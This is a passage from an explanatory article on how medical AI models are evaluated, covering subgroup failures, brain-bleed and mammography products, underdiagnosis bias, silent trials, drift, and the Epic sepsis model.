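Drains were visible in 80% of the collapsed lungs, so the easier group largely determined the overall result. (If both groups had shared the same comparison images, the overall AUROC would be 0.91, the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77. The researchers don't explain why the reported figure differs.) Patients with drains also need the model least, because their collapsed lungs are already being treated and are usually not dangerous, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can kill. Sensitivity, AUROC and net benefit all give the two cases equal weight.

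A network that used drains as a shortcut would likely show this gap, but collapsed lungs without drains may also be smaller and harder to see. An input intervention, such as erasing the drain from an image, could separate the two explanations.

A subgroup on which a model performs poorly can also be large. In a set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a model had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal implants and 0.76 for images showing worn joints. Worn joints accounted for 43% of the abnormal images. The original labels marked only 60% of the worn-joint images as abnormal, so the model learned from many mislabelled examples. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this failure would rarely harm anyone, since worn joints are seldom an urgent or surprising finding.

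### A good AUROC with a poor threshold

A model can rank patients well and still give the wrong answer for most of those who are ill. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial language models that accept images on chest X-rays. The models looked for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, with 1,500 images for each condition, half of them positive. Each model had to answer "present" or "absent" and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

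OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best AUROC for all three conditions, from 0.836 to 0.883. But it caught only 29% of the enlarged hearts, 42% of the cases of fluid around the lungs and 4% of the cases of fluid in the lungs (about 32 out of 750). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower AUROC for fluid in the lungs (0.745) and caught 97% of cases, but it raised a false alarm for 76% of the patients without the condition.

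GPT-5.4's AUROC and its sensitivity of 4% are compatible because the researchers calculated AUROC from the model's confidence ratings. They counted an answer of "absent" with 60% confidence as a 40% probability of disease, and "absent" with 95% confidence as 5%. If an ill patient received the first answer and a healthy patient the second, the model had ranked the pair correctly, even though both answers were "absent". A doctor who reads only the answer gets the 4% sensitivity. A developer could use the ratings to set a lower threshold for diagnosing disease, but would have to choose it on one set of patients and test it on another.

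These results apply to the versions available in March and April 2026. The researchers also left out patients who had more than one of the three conditions, so the test is simpler than hospital work.

### Bleeding in the brain, by size and age

Products that detect bleeding in the brain on CT scans are among the most widely studied in radiology. Hospitals use them to move urgent scans up the queue. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, tested one such product on 48,208 scans, 3,136 of which showed a bleed. Its specificity was 97.4%, but its sensitivity depended heavily on the type of bleed:

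| Type of bleed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All bleeds | 81.5% |
| Acute (fresh) | 86.8% |
| Subacute | 69.2% |
| Chronic (old) | 66.8% |
| Larger than 10 mm | 95.9% |
| Small | 75.2% |
| In several compartments of the head | 93.6% |
| In one compartment | 77.8% |

The sensitivity reported for the product's FDA clearance was 93.6%. A difference in the mix of cases could alone produce a gap this large. With the sensitivities above for small and large bleeds, the product would catch 81.5% of bleeds if about 30% of them were large, and 93.6% if about 89% were. The study doesn't establish that case mix caused the gap.

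The reference standard may have made the product look worse than it is. A language model, GPT-4o, extracted the diagnosis from each radiologist's report. If it had wrongly recorded a bleed in just 1% of the roughly 45,000 scans without one, it would have added about 450 false bleeds. The product would have appeared to miss nearly all of these, and they would make up most of the roughly 580 misses counted against it. GPT-4o's errors could also exaggerate the differences between subgroups if they were more common in reports of small or old findings.

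The team later published a larger analysis of 101,944 scans from 17 hospitals. According to Willemink (2026), in *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*, a post for the medical data company Segmed, the product's sensitivity in that analysis was 72.2% among outpatients. Willemink notes that the product did best on large, fresh bleeds, which radiologists already detect well.

Other products show a similar weakness for small bleeds. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four products on emergency scans from a South Korean hospital, with three neuroradiologists providing the reference standard. The products missed between 17% and 35% of small bleeds and none of the large ones. But the study included only 52 bleeds, and its percentages imply that about 23 of these were small, so the best and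 worst products differed by about four patients on small bleeds.

Products also differ from one another. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three products on scans of 3,902 patients at a Stockholm hospital and found sensitivities of 61%, 64% and 90%. The weakest missed 68 of 176 bleeds. Because bleeds were rare, it still classified 95.6% of all patients correctly, and 98.2% of those it cleared had no bleed.

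Sensitivity also varies with the location of the bleed. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that commercial products had an average sensitivity of 89.9% for bleeds in general. For particular types, the average ranged from 83.5% for bleeds beneath the brain's outer lining to 94.8% for those within the brain tissue. These averages come from different sets of studies, so differences between the studies may explain some of the variation.

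### Underdiagnosis by group

Performance can also vary between groups of patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three public sets of chest X-rays and on all three combined (707,626 images). The average AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86. They then measured each patient group's underdiagnosis rate, the share of people with a recorded abnormality whom the classifier labelled as having none.

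In MIMIC-CXR, the dataset with the most information about patients, this rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the classifier missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the CheXpert dataset and in the combined one. In the NIH dataset, the highest rates were among men and people over 80, but the estimate for the over-80s came from only 37 images.

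The groups with more missed illness also tended to have fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the classifiers were systematically labeling these patients as healthy, since random errors would have raised both rates. This could happen if illness is less common in one group, because a classifier may learn to give everyone in that group lower scores, and a single threshold will then miss more of its ill members.

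The labels could also hide missed diagnoses, because computer programs extracted them from radiologists' reports and doctors themselves underdiagnose some of these groups. If a radiologist and the classifier both missed an abnormality, the study would count the classifier's answer as correct.

The choice of measure can also change which group appears worse off. Consider two groups of 1,000 patients, with invented numbers:

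| | Young patients | Old patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 700 |
| Ill, but labelled healthy | 60 | 105 |
| Healthy, and labelled healthy | 720 | 210 |
| Share of ill patients labelled healthy | 30% | 15% |
| Share of "healthy" labels that are wrong | 8% | 33% |

An ill young person is twice as likely as an ill old person to be labelled "healthy", but the label is much more trustworthy for a young person because fewer young people are ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal, in which a smaller share of "healthy" labels were wrong for women and younger patients than for men and older patients. They argue that underdiagnosis matters more when a model decides who sees a doctor first, because a person wrongly labelled healthy may wait longer for care.

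A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group to even out the rates. But small groups have too few patients for an accurate threshold, and the number of thresholds multiplies when groups overlap.

Later audits have found gaps in newer models too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images and text. On MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 images, so small sample size is unlikely to explain the gap.

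The language models that Haupt and colleagues tested showed smaller differences between men and women. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 0.774 in men and 0.744 in women. The gap was wider at the threshold the model used, where it raised false alarms for 51% of men and 60% of women without the condition. An audit that compared only AUROCs would have understated the difference.

### Naming the subgroups in advance

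The most direct way to find a weak subgroup is to decide beforehand which subgroups matter and report the model's performance on each. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises this for models that analyze microscope slides. Its subgroups are based on factors such as patients' age and ethnicity, the stage of disease and the type of scanner. It also advises developers to collect enough cases in each subgroup and record the details needed to assign cases to subgroups.

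Reporting results by subgroup only works for subgroups that somebody has thought of and recorded. The NIH dataset doesn't record chest drains, so comparing results with and without them requires looking at the images again. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the same problem for small differences in how a machine acquires an image, which can harm performance without appearing in hospital records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the details available to developers don't always match the failures that matter to patients.

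### Searching for weak subgroups

An algorithm can search for subgroups that nobody has named. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version of this on the collapsed-lung images. They took the list of numbers the network computes for each image just before its answer, grouped images with similar numbers, and compared the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a group with few errors and 17% of those in a group with many, so a person looking at the two groups would have had a good chance of noticing the pattern.

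The same method failed to separate the worn joints from the other limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* suggests that such searches can fail because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as scanner settings. The network's internal description of the images may then lack the information needed to group them by those differences.

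Health records are easier to search because they already list patients' characteristics. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, developed a search method called AFISP. They demonstrated it on a model they had built to predict which hospital patients would get seriously worse. The test data covered 60,998 stays at five hospitals, and the overall AUROC was 0.986. The method works as follows:

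1. The researchers choose the characteristics that may define a subgroup. They used 91, including age, sex, other illnesses and how the patient came to the hospital.
2. The algorithm estimates the model's expected error for patients with different combinations of these characteristics. It then collects the patients with the largest expected errors and calculates the AUROC among them. In the worst 5% of the data, it was 0.919.
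3. The researchers set a minimum acceptable AUROC. They chose 0.944, the performance of a baseline model, and found that the worst 10% of the data fell below it.
4. A second algorithm looks for simple rules that distinguish this 10% from everyone else. Each rule combines up to three characteristics, such as "anaemia and nonspecific lung disease".
5. The researchers calculate the AUROC for all patients who fit each rule. They keep the rule if the AUROC is clearly below the minimum, after correcting for the number of rules tested, and the difference in error is large enough to matter.

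Thirteen subgroups remained. The model performed worst on the subgroup of 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 subgroups involved a combination of characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would not have found them. Adding more patients with both conditions to the training data improved the model's results for that subgroup and for patients overall.

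A model's AUROC can be low within a subgroup because the patients are hard to rank, rather than because the model is at fault. Ranking a dying patient above a nearly healthy one is easy, and such pairs raise the overall AUROC. Among patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, almost everyone is very ill, so few easy pairs remain. A hospital would still want to know that the model ranks these patients less reliably, but it might have no better model to switch to.

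AFISP can also miss subgroups. A slower program, Slice Finder, checked all 34,716 subgroups defined by one or two characteristics and flagged 748, including all 13 of AFISP's. Many of the 748 overlapped heavily. In simulations where the researchers planted one weak subgroup, Slice Finder found it 95% of the time and AFISP 83%, but with only 50 simulations, this difference could be due to chance. Neither program can find a subgroup that is absent from the data or that the chosen characteristics do not describe.

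### Reviewing errors and collecting hard cases

A person can also look for patterns in a model's mistakes without a list of subgroups, as the radiologist did with the missed collapsed lungs. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, an evaluation of RAPID ICH, reviewers examined the product's eight missed bleeds and 203 false alarms. The missed bleeds measured up to 6 mm. Thickening of the brain's outer lining explained 71 of the false alarms, and harmless calcium deposits explained 58.

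Reviewing a model's errors can suggest which kinds of cases to check, but it doesn't give the error rate for those cases. If most of the patients a model misses have small bleeds, this may only mean that most bleeds are small. To find the rate, the reviewer also has to count the small bleeds that the model caught, which is why the radiologist in the chest drain study went on to label the other test images. Reviewers may also overlook a pattern that appears only once or twice among the errors.

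Once researchers suspect a weakness, they can build a challenge set, a collection of hard cases chosen to test it. For collapsed lungs, the set might contain several hundred untreated patients from many hospitals. It should also include healthy patients whose images look similar, since a model could otherwise succeed by calling every image positive.

Järlevi and colleagues' study includes a small set of hard cases, 24 bleeds that the first radiologist missed. Two of the products caught three each, and the third caught 17. The third product's sensitivity on these bleeds was 71%, lower than its overall 90%, but it could still have helped that radiologist. The other two would have added little.

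How researchers select the hard cases affects the result. The first radiologist scores zero on those 24 bleeds by definition, so the set cannot fairly compare that radiologist with the products. Similarly, a set built from one model's mistakes will favour its competitors. Sensitivity on a challenge set also does not predict overall sensitivity in a clinic, where most cases are easier.

### How many cases a subgroup needs

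Finding no errors in a subgroup is weak evidence of reliability if the subgroup is small. Suppose a model catches all 50 patients with a rare disease. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of no misses in 50 independent cases would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that misses about 6% of such patients. When there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

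| Cases with no misses | Highest miss rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

In the South Korean study, the four products missed none of the roughly 29 large bleeds, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%.

Even a small subgroup can reveal a large failure. In the example at the start of this section, the model caught 20 of 50 patients with the rare form. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is wide, from about 28% to 54%, but far below 96%. Showing that a model is safe for a subgroup takes many more cases. If 3% of a hospital's patients have the disease and 5% of those have the rare form, the hospital would need about 200,000 patients to obtain 300 rare cases. A challenge set drawn from many hospitals is often the only practical way to collect that many.

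Testing many subgroups creates the opposite problem, because some will look weak by chance. If a model performs equally well in 20 separate subgroups and researchers test each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look weak. With 34,716 subgroups, about 1,700 would look weak by chance.

Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Subbaswamy and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which starts with the strongest result, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, and then relaxes the threshold slightly for each weaker result in turn. With 20 subgroups, the strongest result would need a p-value below 0.0025, which means chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 400 tests. The correction reduces false alarms but makes a real failure in a small subgroup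 harder to detect.

Researchers can limit this loss by naming, before the test, a few subgroups in which a missed diagnosis would be especially harmful. A wider search can then suggest other subgroups, which researchers should test on new patients. AFISP finds its 13 subgroups and estimates their AUROCs on the same records, so they still need testing on new patients.

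## Watching a model in live care without randomisation

A retrospective study tests a model on records already collected, cleaned and matched to outcomes. In live care, the model has to work with whatever data exist when the prediction is due. Prospective studies can reveal the problems this causes, such as images in an unfamiliar format, missing blood results, or warnings that come after the doctor has already acted.

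Three designs study a model in live care without randomisation. In silent mode, the model runs but staff do not see its output. In a live cohort study, staff use the model and researchers follow what happens, often alongside a comparison group. In a before-and-after comparison, researchers compare patients from before the hospital introduced the model with patients from afterwards.

### Silent mode

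*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset. In a silent trial on live data from 523 kidneys at a Toronto children's hospital, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney.

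The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. Adding age and kidney side to the model's inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.84. Because the team had used the first silent trial to find this fix, it tested a retrained model in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.92. The retrained model would still have flagged almost half of the kidneys without a blockage. The failure in the first trial did not affect anyone's treatment because the clinicians never saw the model's output.

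Silent mode also limits a model to the data available at the time of prediction. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long children would stay in hospital. During a six-month silent run covering 1,052 admissions, the model made each prediction on admission, so it could not use tests or notes from later in the stay.

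A silent run can still have a weak reference standard. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammography model on stored images from 115,973 British women. The model's sensitivity was 91% for cancers that the original screening had found. When the researchers also counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, it was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. A silent study lasting a few weeks can only use the first count. If only the model flags a cancer, nobody investigates, and the study records a false alarm even if the woman has cancer.

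*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUROC and similar measures, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against a clinical diagnosis made in the same setting. The review found no formal guidelines for running these trials.

### Drift

Drift is a change over time in patients, equipment or clinical practice that makes a model's past results a poor guide to its current ones. Kelly and colleagues found drift when they ran the Google model silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. They had set its threshold for recall (calling a woman back for more tests) using images from around 2016. Across 9,266 women, the model ranked images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98. But at that threshold it would have recalled far more women than the first human reader did,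 so the researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks.

| | Model, old threshold | First reader, same period | Model, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers had aimed to keep the model's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The new threshold achieved this at the first service but not at the second.

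New equipment was one likely cause. In the stored images, the model recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer type of machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the same manufacturer's older one. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a study of 22,673 mammograms from Siemens, Philips and GE machines, also found large differences between devices, though its data included only 115 cancers found at screening. Human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women.

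Drift is hard to detect in screening because cancers are rare. The London study found 73 cancers in about two months, and results varied widely from week to week. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing the model with human readers in a single subgroup would take 150 to 200 cancers. They used the recall rate as an early warning because it is available immediately, but a rise in that rate could come from extra false alarms or extra cancers.

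In the silent run, the model returned its reading within about 18 minutes, whereas the first human reading typically took two days. But the national screening software could not receive the model's results automatically, and eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed still organised the work on paper.

### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use the AI

Researchers have to study a model in use to learn how staff respond to it, because silent mode cannot show this. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of a model in use at 12 German screening sites. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read the mammograms of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI product.

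In German breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations, 57% of the total, as "normal". If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear, a "safety net" displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software, and the other 201,079 women formed the control group. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

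The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, because it had better zoom tools and because sharing annotations at the consensus meeting was easier if everyone used the same program. As a result, suspicious examinations were more common in the control group, which would tend to make the AI group's detection rate look too low.

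Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit during the study and changed their analysis. They estimated the probability, p, that radiologists would use the AI for a given examination, based on its tag and on which radiologists read it. They then used overlap weighting, which gives each examination read with AI a weight of 1 − p and each one read without it a weight of p. If a pair of radiologists used AI for 95 of 100 similar examinations, the 95 get a weight of 0.05 each and the other five get 0.95 each, so both groups have a total weight of 4.75. For a pair that used AI for 50 of the 100, each group would have a total weight of 25. The result therefore depends mostly on radiologists who often read examinations both with and without AI.

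The study's raw counts show how much the adjustment matters:

| | Women | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal, AI group | 154,891 | 12.3 | 0.13 |
| Tagged normal, control group | 107,164 | 10.8 | 0.23 |
| Not tagged normal, AI group | 105,848 | 91.6 | 15.7 |
| Not tagged normal, control group | 93,915 | 69.9 | 12.5 |
| All, AI group | 260,739 | 44.5 | 6.4 |
| All, control group | 201,079 | 38.4 | 6.0 |

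Without adjustment, the AI group had 8% more cancers detected and 16% more recalls. Giving both groups the same mix of tags would raise the difference in detection to about 23%, but it would also widen the difference in recalls, because the AI group had more recalls in both categories. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment for which radiologists read the images. One explanation is that the radiologists who used AI most often tended to recall more women even without it.

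As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo, which should have had no effect, in place of the AI. The estimated effect on detection was 0.8% (95% confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%). The researchers conclude that no bias remained, but the interval includes biases more than half as large as the 17.6% effect.

The safety net gives more direct evidence that the AI helped. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 warnings, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

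However, detection is a surrogate outcome. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years to learn whether fewer cancers appear between screenings.

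### AI as a third reader

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) used the AI software Transpara for all 15,356 women in their study, at six sites of one German screening unit, so radiologists did not choose which examinations to read with AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination that Transpara gave its highest risk score then went to the consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had cleared it. Researchers also tested Transpara in the Swedish randomised trial MASAI.

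| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at the consensus meeting | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 15.2% | 13.7% |

The AI increased detection by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 16.8%). Since every woman had both kinds of reading, differences between groups of women cannot explain this result. But adding a reader that can only refer more cases was unlikely to reduce detection, so the main question is how many extra discussions and recalls it causes. Finding the ten additional cancers took 861 more discussions and 149 more recalls. About one in 15 of these additional recalls found a cancer, compared with about one in seven of the recalls prompted by the radiologists.

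The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a type that usually grows slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to be cautious about replacing a radiologist with the software. The combined sensitivity of 100% that Lehnen and colleagues report also has limited meaning, because they did not follow the women for long enough to find cancers that both the radiologists and the AI had missed.

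### Before and after

A hospital that gives a model to everyone at once has no comparison group, so it may compare its results with earlier ones. But other things change over the same period. In the London study, the first reader's recall rate at one service rose from 3.8% to 4.7% within weeks, while at the other it fell from 5.3% to 4.7%. The model was silent, so it could not have caused either change. If staff had started to use it between the two periods, someone comparing results before and after might have attributed both changes to the model.

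Longer studies face larger changes, such as new drugs, new staff and seasonal illness. Researchers can reduce the problem by tracking outcomes for several years before the hospital introduces the model, or by comparing the hospital with a similar one that did not introduce it. Both methods assume that nothing else important changed when the model arrived.

### When success looks like failure

A hospital may instead monitor whether the model stays accurate, but treatment based on the model's predictions changes the outcomes used to judge it.

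Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, the flagged patients have a 40% risk of a serious event, and the other 900 have a 4% risk. The hospital then starts treating everyone the model flags, which halves their risk. The middle column below shows the result.

| | Before the model guides care | Flagged patients gain an effective treatment | Flagged patients lose an effective treatment |
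|---|---|---|---|
| Events among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Events among 900 others | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 36% | 63% |
| AUROC of the alert | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Effect on patients | | 20 fewer events | 20 more events |

Every measure of accuracy is worse, even though the model has not changed and 20 patients have avoided an event. Drift could produce the same figures. If the patients had changed so that the flagged group's untreated risk was only 20%, and the treatment did nothing, the hospital would also record 20 events, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that works from one that has deteriorated.

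Retraining the model on the new data could make matters worse. It would assign these patients a 20% risk without accounting for the treatment that lowered it. If the threshold for treatment were 30%, the updated model would stop flagging them, and their risk would return to 40%.

The last column shows the opposite case. All 1,000 patients used to receive the treatment, and the risks of 40% and 4% are their risks with it. The hospital decides that treatment is futile for the flagged patients and stops giving it to them. Their risk rises to 60%, which harms 20 more patients but makes the model appear more accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy, and their radiotherapy example, described earlier, works the same way. They note that doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients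 with a poor outlook.

In their simplified setting, the meaning of a change in AUROC depends on whether the hospital used to treat everybody or nobody:

| Use of the model | Earlier policy | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
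| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated a range of realistic treatment effects. Harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment worked well on average. The researchers criticise American and European regulators' guidance for focusing on predictive performance after a model enters use, and recommend monitoring changes in treatment and patient outcomes as well.

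### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random share of patients. The hospital can then use their outcomes without the model to measure both the model's accuracy and its effect. However, patients may be harmed if their doctors receive no alert. In the example, a hospital that withheld 10% of alerts would need roughly 50 flagged patients without alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in risk from 40% to 20%. About ten of them would have an event that treatment could have prevented. Doctors may also learn from the alerts they do see and treat the other patients differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore favour a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to have access to the model or not.

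Researchers can use causal modelling without withholding anything. They use records of who received treatment to estimate each patient's risk with and without it, rather than predicting what will happen under current care. A related method, off-policy evaluation, uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different treatment policy, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it for choosing between models before a trial. But these methods need data on every important reason for treating one patient and not another, and some untreated patients at each level of risk. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, no data remain on what happens to such patients without treatment. PRAIM had a similar problem with radiologists who almost always or almost never used AI, and addressed it with overlap weighting, which largely left them out.

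Hospitals can also monitor a model's inputs, such as patients' ages, the share of missing blood results or the type of scanner. This gives early warning because it does not require waiting for outcomes, and treatment given after an alert does not alter the inputs already recorded. However, many changes in inputs are harmless. In the kidney study, age and side both changed, but the file format caused most of the drop in performance. Monitoring inputs can also miss a change in how they relate to disease, for example when a new treatment lowers the risk for patients whose records look the same as before.

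Another approach is to check each prediction as it arrives. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a monitor that estimates how confident a radiologist should be in the main model's output for a given scan. A low score prompts the radiologist to look more closely or ask for a second opinion. If the main model was right, the warning wastes time and may reduce trust in the system.

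### Evaluation in stages

Researchers often propose a sequence of studies. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, sets out six stages for models that help doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs:

1. Develop the model on past data and test it internally.
2. Test it on patients from other places and later periods.
3. Run it in silent mode.
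4. Let a small number of clinicians use it, and study how they work with it.
5. Compare care with and without it in a randomised trial.
6. Monitor it for drift, unequal performance and safety problems.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the fourth stage, the first small studies in which a model affects real care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They compare this stage to the early phases of drug testing, in which researchers check safety before running a large trial. The guideline has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. Researchers use it to report whether the model was useful and safe on a small scale, how people interacted with it, and what they learned for a larger trial. It does not require any particular study design.

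The review *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* applied the checklist to studies of AI for this eye disease. It notes that researchers define early live evaluation less clearly than they do the phases of drug testing.

Software updates also complicate a fixed sequence, because results from one version may not apply to the next. During PRAIM, Vara updated its software ten times and changed the underlying AI models three times, so the reported detection rates are averages over several versions.

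## Sepsis alerts measured in several ways

Epic Systems' electronic record software covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to the company's chief executive, cited in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The software includes a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score reaches the hospital's threshold. Hospitals have used two versions of the model, with published AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94. The second version is better than the first, but much of the range in AUROCs comes from how researchers decided when sepsis began and which scores to count.

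### When sepsis begins

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers apply a definition to the hospital's records afterwards. The usual one in research is Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a patient as having sepsis if the record showed two things close together:

- Suspected infection: a clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid, and the patient received at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it.
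- Organ dysfunction: the patient's SOFA score, which grades how badly the main organs are failing, changed by two points or more between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

Sepsis was taken to begin when the patient first met the definition. The first condition depends entirely on what clinicians did. If nobody recognises or treats a patient's sepsis, the patient does not count as a case, and a correct alert for that patient counts as a false alarm.

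The recorded start of sepsis can also come later than when clinicians would want to act. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 start time (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). An alert three hours before the recorded start could therefore still come four hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

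### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from the patient's record. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

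Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between claimed and measured accuracy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria instead and left out scores from after clinicians had acted.

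Epic objected to the choice of threshold and argued to Healthcare IT News (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would do so, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. Epic also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These were flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. They made up one in 38 flagged hospitalisations, so staff would have had to check many other patients to help them.

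### How doctors' suspicions leak into the score

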